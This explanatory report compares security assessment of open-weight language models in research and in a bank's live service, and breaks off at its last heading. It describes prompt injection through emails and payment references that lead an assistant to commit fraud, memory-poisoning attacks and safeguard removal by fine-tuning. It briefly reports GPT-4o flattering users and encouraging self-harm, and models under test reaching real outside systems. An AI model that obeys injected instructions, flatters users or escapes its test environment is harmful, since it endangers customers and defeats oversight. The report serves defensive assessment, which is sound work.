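# Assessing the security of openly released language models for research and for regulated use

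## What is an openly released language model, and what is a threat model?

A large language model is a computer system that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment should come next. Its behaviour depends mostly on its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve these predictions. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without the training data and code. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the GLM series from the Chinese company Z.ai are all open-weight. Customers use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, by sending requests to a service, and they never receive the weights.

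Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by "only several months", according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). CAISI, a US government testing centre, reported one such gap in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). That model, released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. So the same free model can serve a student's experiment or a bank's customer service desk. A threat model is a statement of who might attack the model in a particular setting and what they could damage, and whether the model is secure enough for that setting depends on both.

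### What the download contains

Most users download open-weight models from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. The download is a folder of files, and the weights take up nearly all of it. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated that loading them requires at least 11 of Nvidia's H100 processors, at roughly $25,000 each. Many models are far smaller. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) looked mostly at models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which a single graphics processor or a small cluster can probably run.

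The other files are tiny, but the weights are little use without them. The tokenizer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a number, because the model computes only with numbers. The chat template is a short script that turns a conversation into one long string, with markers separating the operator's instructions from the user's message. A tuned model learns those markers in training, and with the wrong template it may answer badly or fail to follow its instructions. A configuration file records the model's internal dimensions, often alongside default settings such as how much randomness to use in choosing each token. The accompanying licence sets the terms of use, though the US telecommunications agency NTIA observed in its 2024 report on open weights that such restrictions can be hard to enforce. In the model card, the developer describes the model's technical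 details, intended uses and test results.

The weights come without the software that runs them, so a user installs inference software, such as vLLM or llama.cpp, and adds any filters for harmful requests and answers. Two people with identical weights can therefore have systems that behave differently. The wording around a question can also affect performance. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. An assessor, the person who judges whether a model may be used for a stated purpose, has to examine the assembled system as well as the weights.

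Most openly released language models are not open source, although people often call them that. Miller and colleagues reserve the term for models with open weights and code, adequately documented training data and a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes seven levels of openness, from fully closed to fully open. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are at the level where only the weights are available. BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, is one level higher, with its data and code also available but under use restrictions. Missing training data limits security work, because an assessor can test what an open-weight model does but cannot inspect the data it learned from.

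### Tuning, shrinking and running a model

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. The first, pretraining on enormous amounts of text, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may reply with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Further training turns it into a tuned model that answers questions and follows instructions. Part of this training, called safety tuning, makes the model refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. Its effects are stored in the weights, so they are included in the download, but later training can weaken them, sometimes by accident. Developers often publish the base and tuned versions together under nearly the same name, so a deployer (the organisation that puts a model into use and is responsible for the result) needs to know which one it has.

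Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, such as a hospital's discharge letters or text in a language that the developer neglected. It takes far less computation than training from scratch, but adjusting every weight of Llama 3.1 405B still requires about four times the memory needed to load the model. Less demanding methods, of which low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the best known, train a small set of additional weights and leave the original weights unchanged.

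Quantisation means storing the parameters at lower precision so that the model runs on less hardware. At one byte per parameter instead of two, Llama 3.1 405B shrinks to 405 gigabytes and fits on eight H100s. Quantisation also changes the model. CAISI tested a quantised GLM-5.2, apparently the same version that Z.ai serves to its own users, and checked that it had lost little ability by reproducing the developer's scores on two benchmarks. Those benchmarks cover science and mathematics questions, so they could miss a change in safety behaviour. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists quantisation among the modifications known to impair safety.

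Self-hosting means running downloaded weights on machines the deployer controls, whether owned or rented from a cloud provider. Hosted access means sending requests to a model that someone else runs. Open-weight models can be used either way, because developers and third parties also sell hosted access to them. Customers with hosted access don't need their own hardware to run the model, but Solaiman and colleagues point out that the host can monitor requests, cut users off and change the model without notice. Test results from one arrangement may not hold for the other. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and warned that hosted versions might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

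### What publication changes for good

Once weights are public, anyone can alter them. Users can switch off filters outside the model, and with enough fine-tuning they can undo the safeguards inside it. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. An honest deployer, who wants to keep these safeguards, worries that the copy it downloads may have passed through several people or organisations, any of which could have added harmful behaviour.

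Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of its open model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues put at over 3 million downloads a month. Hugging Face can take down a model's page, but existing copies still work and people can share them. The French company Mistral published one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. A developer can publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make anyone install it, so a deployer that hosts its own copy keeps every flaw until it replaces the model.

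This permanence also has an upside, because nobody can withdraw or quietly change a self-hosted model. Miller and colleagues note that when developers retire old versions of closed models, research findings based on those versions become impossible to replicate.

The third change is that no central party can monitor the copies in use. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the developer can no longer monitor deployments, spot patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. This also makes self-hosting attractive to organisations with confidential records, because they can use a model without sharing data with its developer. But it leaves the deployer to do the monitoring that the provider of a closed model would at least partly do.

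What a developer does before publication therefore matters a great deal. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Tse and colleagues add that vetted security partners evaluated the model first, and they cite the release as a good example of staging. Z.ai co-wrote their framework, so it is partly praising its own work.

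### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what someone wants to protect and how it might come to harm. People were making such descriptions long before computers, and the word "model" here has nothing to do with machine learning. Six parts are enough for most purposes, and the table shows them for a school that keeps next week's exam papers in a cupboard.

| Part | What it settles | The school's exam papers |
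|---|---|---|
| Asset | What needs protecting | The secrecy of Monday's chemistry paper |
| Adversary | Who might attack it | A pupil who wants a better mark |
| Capability | What that adversary can do | Walks the corridors all day and can pick up a stray key, but cannot force a steel door |
| Route | How the adversary reaches the asset | The cupboard at lunchtime, or a spare copy left on the photocopier |
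| Consequence | What follows if the attack works | The exam board cancels the results of 120 candidates |
| Assumptions | What the analysis takes for granted | Both teachers with keys are honest, and the papers arrived sealed |

A sound lock and a quick check of the photocopier are enough to stop this pupil, but the same cupboard would fail against a burglar with a crowbar. We therefore can't say whether the cupboard is secure until we specify the adversary and the capability. The last row is easy to overlook, and it is often where security fails. If one of the two teachers sells the paper, the exam leaks even though the lock worked.

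Tests of language models have the same structure, though testers sometimes leave parts of it implicit. CAISI measured how well GLM-5.2 resists agent hijacking, in which an attacker makes a model that uses tools obey instructions hidden in the material it reads. In a simulated office, the testers tried four malicious tasks through emails, calendar events and documents. They simulated two attackers. The first copied attacks from the internet, and the best of 31 public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. The second, more capable attacker used an automated search to find an attack tailored to the model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of that search than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the American closed models. The finding that GLM-5.2 was never hijacked therefore applies only to the first attacker. The consequence row stays blank because the emails were synthetic and only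 a deployer knows what its real mailboxes contain.

Much of the published work on open weights uses a release threat model, in which a developer or government asks what harm other people could do with the published file. Tse and colleagues divide those people into four grades by capability:

- ordinary users, who leave the weights alone and rely on ready-made tricks
- skilled developers with a single computing node and public fine-tuning tools
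- professional teams that can retrain the whole model
- well-resourced actors with money and computing power comparable to the developer's own

They warn against considering each grade alone, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and republish the model for everyone else. A researcher with a contained test machine and a bank with live customer accounts would each fill in the six rows differently.

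### Who assesses a model, and what the verdict decides

An organisation's own security team is usually the first to assess a model, and decides whether it goes into service, for which tasks and under what restrictions. Internal or external auditors later check whether the organisation followed its rules and kept the evidence. They report to the board, or to a customer who has asked for assurance. A bank's or hospital's regulator judges mainly the organisation that runs the model, and may be able to order changes or impose penalties.

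The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US standards agency. It was renamed because the federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists work on voluntary standards, evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and the study of foreign systems for backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when a particular trigger is present. The list includes no power to approve or ban a model. But NIST also describes an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's buying agency, to support AI evaluation during procurement, so the centre's findings can still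 affect purchases.

Such an evaluator decides what to look for based on its own threat model. In July 2026 the centre and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, four days before the deadline for releasing the model's weights. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. These findings are useful to a government worried about hackers, but the assessment does not address whether a customer's message could trick the model into revealing another customer's balance, which a bank might want to know.

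The developer's own tests may not fill the gap. Paskov and three colleagues reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), published by the research organisation RAND, proposes four approaches suited to the particular risks of open weights. Developers had used all four for one family and none for most of the others.

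## How does the threat model change when a model moves from research to live service?

Moonshot AI has published the weights of Kimi K3, so a government analyst, a doctoral student and a bank can all download the same files. The analyst uses a release threat model, which covers what strangers could do with the weights. Most of the people at risk never chose to use Kimi K3. The student uses a research threat model. The setting is contained, a failure mostly counts as a finding, and the main worry is whether the experiment will give a true result. The bank needs an operational threat model because it will use the model with real customers and their data, and will answer to a regulator for what happens.

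A model can do well on one of these questions and badly on another, so an assessor using a published security result should check which question the testers were trying to answer.

### What strangers could do with the weights

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, is about release. It covers only open-weight models near the frontier of capability, and it judges a release along four dimensions:

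- **Deployment environment** is where people run the model and under what rules. The provider of a closed model can enforce the same settings on everyone, while open weights may end up in a hospital or in someone's bedroom.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. It includes attackers, but also operators' mistakes and faults from training.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do with no extra safeguards around it.
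- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for instance because firms patch their software quickly or DNA suppliers screen their orders.

A release crosses the threshold when the environment, threat source and capability together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no units for measuring any of these and call for a holistic judgment, so two careful assessors could disagree about the same model. The threshold also changes over time, and a capability that is too dangerous to publish this year may be acceptable once defenders have caught up.

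The four grades of attacker described earlier, from ordinary users to well-resourced actors, belong under threat source. A company that runs a closed model can admit some of these people and ban others, but publishing the weights gives all of them access at once. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They consider it enough to test a closed model as the provider runs it, with its monitoring and refusals in place, but they judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it by fine-tuning. Prompting the model and reading its replies gives only a lower bound on that capability.

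The framework places a model in one of three zones. Green means full release, yellow means the developer stages the release or restricts access, and red means suspension. These are all decisions for the developer, so the framework offers little to a bank's assessor deciding whether to deploy a model that is already public. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that open release shifts the burden of managing risk downstream. If many applications rely on a few base models, a flaw in one model spreads to every application built on it.

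### Hacking skill and the risk to a deployer

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 is of the same kind. UK AISI and CAISI gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scored how far it got towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The most capable models achieved it in an average of 20 of the 41 cases. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. That network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a way through. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it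 to and gave it initial access.

These results were soon out of date. In October Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed cyber-related data from the training material. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported that the company did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on new simulated networks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it is the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, and that each successful Kimi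 attack cost about $42. Neither model broke into the hardest network, though two closed OpenAI models had already done so. Moonshot therefore kept to its aim as worded, but a limit tied to the frontier allows a developer to release models with greater cyber capability each time the closed models improve.

The lag between closed and open models is important information for a government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July, and the institute treats it as time for defenders to prepare. In the terms of the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, defenders can use that time to build resilience.

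For a bank, the same findings are more relevant to what attackers could do than to the product it might deploy. Criminals can use Kimi K3.1 Pro against the bank whether or not the bank runs it, so declining to deploy the model does not reduce that danger. Hacking skill in the bank's own copy matters mainly if the copy has access to tools it could hack with. An assistant that can only look up an account and freeze a card can do little with knowledge of browser flaws. If the bank gives it a command line on the internal network, anyone who hijacks it can use that skill.

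CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately for willingness to assist misuse and resistance to hijacking. The model never refused to help on ten exploit-development tasks, which is a concern under a release threat model. None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded against it, which is somewhat reassuring for a deployer. Averaging these results into a single "security score" would mislead both deployers and those assessing the risks of release.

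Even under the release threat model, capability is only part of risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) breaks risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating the damage. A benchmark's designers identify the hazard when they choose a task, and the model's score is some evidence of frequency, since attackers prefer tools that work. But frequency also depends on whether the tool saves attackers money, lets them target more victims or helps them evade defences, and damage depends on who adopts it. The paper's examples predate the current generation of models, but its argument doesn't depend on them.

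### One model in a university and in a bank

Suppose a university group wants to know which requests an open-weight model refuses. The researchers put it on a machine with no network connection and give it 2,000 published test prompts. Meanwhile, a bank installs the same version to read customers' messages and act on them through account tools. The table compares the two uses.

| | University refusal study | Bank's message assistant |
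|---|---|---|
| Data | Public prompts and the model's replies | Names, balances, payment histories, complaints |
| Users | Four researchers who know what they are dealing with | Any customer, including confused and dishonest ones |
| Untrusted input | Almost none, since the group has read the prompts | Every message, attachment and payment reference |
| Tool permissions | None; the model only returns text | Looks up accounts, freezes cards, opens disputes |
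| Duration | Six weeks | Years |
| Volume | 2,000 prompts in total | 50,000 messages a day |
| Change control | Freeze one version until the paper is out | Update when needed, after tests and approval |
| Liability | To an ethics board, reviewers and the university | To customers, courts and the regulator |
| Meaning of a failure | A data point | A loss, a complaint or a reportable incident |

The university mainly needs to protect the validity of its result. Hardly anyone has a reason to attack it, and the most likely threat is a mistake by the group itself. The group assumes that the file is the model named on the label and that the machine is isolated. The second assumption can fail when a model has tools. During 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under security test had got into real outside systems, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026)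 concerns an incident at AISI in July 2026. In the cases Anthropic described in its assessment, a misconfiguration had connected a supposed simulation to the internet. The refusal study is safer than those tests because its model can only write text.

The bank has more to lose. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) lists three goals an attacker might have against a hospital's system: manipulating clinical guidance, leaking patient records, or cutting off access to them. Attackers might have similar goals against a bank, involving money instead of treatment. The bank's adversaries include fraudsters, customers testing what they can get away with, and people without an account who can send a payment with a message attached. The bank also assumes that its account tools check who is making a request before acting on it, regardless of the model's output. If that assumption is wrong, a good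 model will not be enough to protect the bank.

Much of the difference depends on how the bank builds the system around the weights. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences and sorts the threats by design choice. In a plain chatbot, the user controls everything the model receives. In an application, other software assembles the prompt, and an agent also decides on actions and calls tools. Each of these steps adds places where hostile text can enter or do damage. When many users share one running model, a fault can leak one person's conversation into another's. This cannot happen in the university, where one researcher at a time sends public prompts. If the bank keeps training the model on customers' feedback, every customer can also slightly influence its future behaviour.

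The difference in volume matters because a live service can regularly produce faults that research testing is likely to miss. Suppose the model does something harmful at random in one reply out of 10,000. The university's 2,000 prompts have an 82% chance of missing the fault, while the bank would encounter it about five times a day. Attackers add to the bank's risk because they search for the fault deliberately and have years to find it.

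Running a service over time also allows a kind of attack that does not exist in the laboratory. The researchers start each prompt with nothing carried over from earlier ones, but a useful assistant may keep notes on a customer between conversations. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attack on Microsoft's M365 Copilot that used such memory. Once an attacker's rule is stored, it can come back in a later session looking like trusted guidance, even though it arrived from an untrusted document. A defence that limits what untrusted text can do in the current session does not cover this, so the bank would need separate controls on what the model may write to memory and reuse.

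The researchers want nothing to change until they have finished, but the bank cannot freeze its system for years because it will have to replace any version that turns out to be flawed. Each replacement casts doubt on the tests the bank ran on the old version. Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change, such as new training or a new ability to use tools. The same rule makes sense for a deployer. If a bank adds a "transfer money" tool to an assistant that only answered questions before, it has a new system to assess, even though the weights are identical.

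Legal liability can differ because some AI laws exempt research but not a bank's live service. Licence obligations can also differ. TechInformed, a trade publication, reported that the Kimi K3 licence requires branding on products above certain user or revenue thresholds but exempts internal use, defined as use that does not make the software, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. A refusal study on a closed machine is clearly internal, but a bank whose customers read the model's replies would have to check whether it still qualifies for the exemption.

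### Flaws that matter in one place and not the other

A model may be too willing to follow instructions in the text it reads. If one of the university's test prompts contains such an instruction and the model follows it, the researchers get an odd reply, which they record and might report in their paper. No data leaves the machine, and the model triggers no tools.

In the bank, a customer asks the assistant to explain a recent payment. The assistant looks up the transaction and reads the payment reference, which a stranger wrote. If it follows an instruction in that reference, it may act on the customer's account with the bank's permissions. This is agent hijacking, and the harm depends mostly on which tools the assistant can use. If it can only read the logged-in customer's account, the attacker might get it to give a misleading answer. If it can change contact details or open disputes,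 the attacker can use it to commit fraud.

The bank can't solve this by blocking every instruction in a document. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." That sentence is just content if the user asked for a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions. Labelling sources as trusted or untrusted helps, but the labels can be wrong. For example, the system may well treat the bank's own database as trusted, even though it contains payment references, which anyone with a few pence to send can write.

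How often such attacks work depends heavily on the setting. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports a 65.1% success rate across 3,000 attempts to inject malicious instructions while five models produced industrial documents. CAISI's public attacks on GLM-5.2 all failed. The models, tasks and attacks all differed, so the bank could not assume that either rate applies to its own system and would have to test it.

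A flaw can also ruin the study without harming anyone. For example, one researcher might rebuild the test machine halfway through and download the model again. The name is the same, but the developer has since corrected the chat template. If the group ran its medical prompts before the change and its chemistry prompts after it, a difference in refusals between the two topics may come from the template. The result is then worthless, and the group cannot work out what went wrong unless someone kept the old files.

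In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for nine common pitfalls in all 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and every paper had at least one pitfall. More than a fifth had "model ambiguity", where a reader cannot tell exactly which version of a model the researchers used. In the team's own experiments, the version and the level of quantisation both changed how well a model resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its refusals. They recommend that researchers record the quantisation level and the exact snapshot, such as the identifier of a particular upload.

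The same template correction may well cause the bank no trouble. If the assistant's answers stay accurate and its tools still check permissions, customers will notice nothing, and the correction may even improve the assistant. The bank still has good reason to control changes, because an unrecorded change would breach its own procedures and a worse version could hurt people. But unlike the university, which needs the version to stay the same, the bank mostly cares whether the new one is good enough.

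Leaked test questions are an even clearer example. When Evertz and colleagues included 20% of the test data in fine-tuning, the F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. For a researcher, that is a false result. A bank customer who asks how to replace a lost card is unaffected if the model has seen the question before, and the bank suffers only if it relied on the inflated score when it chose the model.

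### How realistic are the attackers in academic papers?

The research literature describes hundreds of attacks, and an assessor needs to know which of them apply to a live service. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. They found that weaknesses often lay in the ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models. They complained that academic work mostly studied a single model by itself, facing an attacker who could make only tiny changes to an image, while real attackers had cruder methods that were more likely to be used and just as hard to stop.

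Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) measured the mismatch in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023, they ran an anonymous 43-question survey for people who built or ran AI systems, not those who only used ChatGPT. They got 271 responses, 201 of them complete. About half of the respondents had models in production. The questions covered outsiders' access to the training data, the inputs, the model itself and its outputs. Grosse and colleagues then compared the answers with the assumptions in published papers on the six most studied attacks.

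| Attack | Common assumption in research | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning (spoiling a model through its training data) | Attacker alters 10–30% of the data (13 of 16 papers) | Outsiders could reach the training data in 6.6% of cases |
| Backdoor | Attacker alters 10–30% of the data (20 of 32 papers) | Outsiders could reach both training data and inputs in 4.7% |
| Evasion (inputs built to cause errors), with the weights | Full access to the model | 4.1% |
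| Evasion, without the weights | 100–1,000 queries (8 of 11 papers) | 34.6% were open to the attack, but only 4.8% allowed that number of queries |
| Model stealing (copying a model by querying it) | 100–100,000 queries (25 of 40 papers) | 35.3% were open to it, but only 12.2% allowed that number |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | Queries and their outputs | 37.3% |
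| Attribute inference (finding out properties of the training data) | Access to the weights | 4.8% |

All six attacks were possible somewhere in the sample, but the research tended to assume that attackers had more access than they usually do. Few organisations gave outsiders access to their training data or weights. For queries, 36.5% allowed none, about 16% allowed fewer than 100 and a similar share set no limit, while most papers studied the range between these extremes. Respondents described their own systems, so the survey covers only the access routes they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the true exposure may be higher. The sample also leans towards Europe and North America, and fewer than 5% of respondents worked in finance or insurance.

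The survey also covered machine learning of every kind, much of it on small tables of data. Only 4.1% of respondents faced an attacker who could both see inside the model and send it inputs, but this reassuring figure does not carry over to open-weight language models. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* notes that such an attacker may first have to break into the infrastructure to learn the parameters. An attacker can skip this step when a bank deploys a public model, because anyone who finds out or guesses which model it uses can download the same weights and test attacks on them without limit. The bank's own fine-tuning would make that copy less exact, though an attack that works on the original may still work on the tuned version. So the assumption that attackers can see inside the model, which was too generous to them for most systems in 2023, is about right here.

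Some backdoor research also matched how organisations already use models. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, and 12 of the 32 backdoor papers studied that situation. An attacker who tampers with a model before the organisation downloads it does not need access to the organisation's training data.

The gap has since closed only in part. Researchers now work much more on agents that read hostile text and use tools, which is close to what the bank is building. But Chang and colleagues, in work with Microsoft's security response centre published in November 2026, found that the tests cover a narrow range of attacks. They described prompt injection along nine dimensions, such as whether the source is trusted, whether the instruction waits for some condition, and whether it aims to change the agent's memory, and used these to classify six real attacks and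 nine popular benchmarks. The real attacks varied widely, while most of the benchmarks covered only a small part of the possible space. Each dimension has two values, which makes 144 possible pairings of values from different dimensions, and 13% of these (about 19) appeared in none of the nine benchmarks. When the researchers generated new variants of 40 existing test cases, some attacks succeeded that the original cases had missed.

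The criticism has therefore changed since 2023. Grosse and colleagues found that research assumed attackers with more access than real ones usually have, while Chang and colleagues found that the attackers it assumed varied too little. None of the later work repeats the survey, so we can't tell from it whether the percentages in the table have changed. A low attack rate on a popular benchmark may mean only that the benchmark lacks the kind of attack the bank will face.

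Researchers have some reason to stop assuming an all-powerful attacker and instead study what criminals actually do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that by early 2025 a founding paper on "adversarial examples", inputs with small, calculated changes that fool a model, had more than 18,000 citations. Yet they knew of no documented case in which a malicious actor had used mathematically optimised adversarial examples to do harm in a live system. People who fooled image systems typically did something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

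There are still strong reasons to assume a worst-case attacker, particularly for open weights. Evtimov and colleagues note that attackers who knew how a defence worked repeatedly broke defences that had scored well on fixed tests. With open weights, a single skilled team can also equip many ordinary attackers. The limits that make an attack impractical today may not last either. Grosse and colleagues warn against basing a security assessment on settings that someone can change, such as a cap on queries. Developers about to publish a model's weights have the strongest reason to assume the worst, because they cannot recall the weights afterwards.

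A bank can use worst-case tests to decide what the assistant should never be able to do, however well the model behaves in trials, and records of actual attacks to decide what to fix this month. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that defenders aim to make attacks require a lot of time and resources, since perfect security is usually unachievable. They also suggest that systems stop responding after several suspicious inputs, because even attackers who knew the system thoroughly seldom succeeded at the first attempt. This limit works less well with a public model, because an attacker can make the first thousand attempts on a private copy, where the bank cannot detect them. But the attacker cannot download the bank's filters, its private instructions or the permission checks in its account tools.

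## Does wide use by researchers show that a model is safe to deploy?

Millions of downloads, a high place on a leaderboard and hundreds of papers suggest that people find an open-weight model useful, but they are weak evidence that it is secure. Researchers mostly choose models for reasons other than security and usually study something else, so a team that wants to deploy the model has little basis for arguing that someone would have found any serious flaw by now.

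### What the popularity figures count

*Learning From the Best* (2026) points out that Hugging Face's download counts include automated requests from scripts and applications. A software company might download the same small model every night to check that its product still works. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), such traffic inflates the totals of small models in particular. The counts can also be far too low, since a bank that downloads a model once and serves a million customers from its own copy adds only one to the total. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the American economy's use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track.

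Old models can collect automated traffic for years. When Miller and colleagues ranked language models by downloads in 2024, GPT-2 came first, five years after OpenAI released it. To reduce this problem, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts at most one download per user per day, and has a separate measure that ignores downloads of models more than a year old. It describes downloads cleaned in this way as by far the most reliable measure of community adoption. *The ATOM Report* found that even the imperfect counts correlate strongly with all the other usage data available. Downloads are therefore a decent measure of popularity, but the assessor needs to know whether the model is safe to deploy.

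A paper that breaks a model's safeguards adds as much to the model's citation count as one that praises it. Citations also don't always track downloads. In Miller and colleagues' data, Alibaba's first Qwen family ranked 15th for downloads, but only 35 papers with at least two citations mentioned it in the title or abstract, compared with 522 for Llama 2, which ranked 75th. Leaderboards mostly rank models by how well they answer test questions, so a model could rank first and still follow every instruction hidden in an email.

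Researchers have good practical reasons for the models they choose. University groups often pick small models because they lack the hardware for large ones. They need a licence that permits the work, and some need the training data or intermediate versions of the model, which few developers publish. Anyone who proposes a new method also has to compare it with older ones, which is easiest on the model that earlier papers used. Each paper about a model therefore gives the next group another reason to use it.

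A more capable model can still attract few users. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, improved on the best previous open-weight models. Yet a month after release, it had only 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters, which may well have deterred users.

### What researchers do with open models

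Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied what researchers do with open models that they could not do with closed ones. They picked eight model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. Each family normally needed a model among the 100 most downloaded on Hugging Face and at least four appearances on its Open LLM Leaderboard, though they relaxed these rules for two Chinese families. For each family, they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. This gave 557 papers, or 516 without duplicates, of which 258 used a model in a way that required its weights.

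The study identified eight kinds of use. The shares in the table below come from the study, and the last column is this report's assessment of what a deployer could learn from each use.

| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Value as security evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Usually little, because the researchers changed the model and measured something else |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | Potentially high, if they were looking for weaknesses |
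| Compression, including quantisation | 27% | Some, if they retested safety on the compressed version |
| Other modifications | 16% | Some, if they tested a defence that the deployer will also use |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | Little |
| Combining models | 8% | Little |
| Hardware benchmarking | 1% | Almost none |
| Prompting | Not counted | Potentially high, since many attacks need only text |

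Many papers did several of these things, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, because researchers can do that with closed models too. Their sample therefore misses some safety testing, and the table doesn't measure how much security research exists. But it does show that we can conclude little from a paper having "used" a model. Two-thirds of these papers fine-tuned the model, often to teach it something such as chemistry or Chinese vocabulary, so a bank that deploys the original would be running a different model from the one they tested.

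The sample also can't show that popular models are safer, because popularity was one of the conditions for inclusion. An assessor would need to compare them with models that researchers ignored, which the study was not designed to do. The study covers only use in published research, and at least one university or other educational organisation contributed to 87% of the papers.

Citations also take time to build up. Miller and colleagues considered only model families released by April 2024, because newer models would have had fewer papers. By the time a model has been widely studied, its developer may have replaced it, and security results for the old version do not automatically apply to the new one, as with Llama 2 and Llama 4.

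### DeepSeek's downloads and its test results

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that they were much easier to hijack and jailbreak than the American models it tested. By then, downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, when R1 came out. An organisation that adopted R1 in the spring because it was widely downloaded would have done so months before these security results were available.

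CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win, and its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". That is a reason for someone else to repeat the tests, which is possible because the weights are public. Results from one company also can't establish a general pattern. CAISI's figures for Kimi K2 Thinking imply that gpt-oss, an American model, had more than twice as many downloads as R1 after a month, so users are not systematically drawn to the weaker models. CAISI later found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. The DeepSeek case shows only that downloads can rise steeply while security is poor, but this is enough to undermine the argument that a model must be secure because many people use it.

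### How much should adoption change an assessor's mind?

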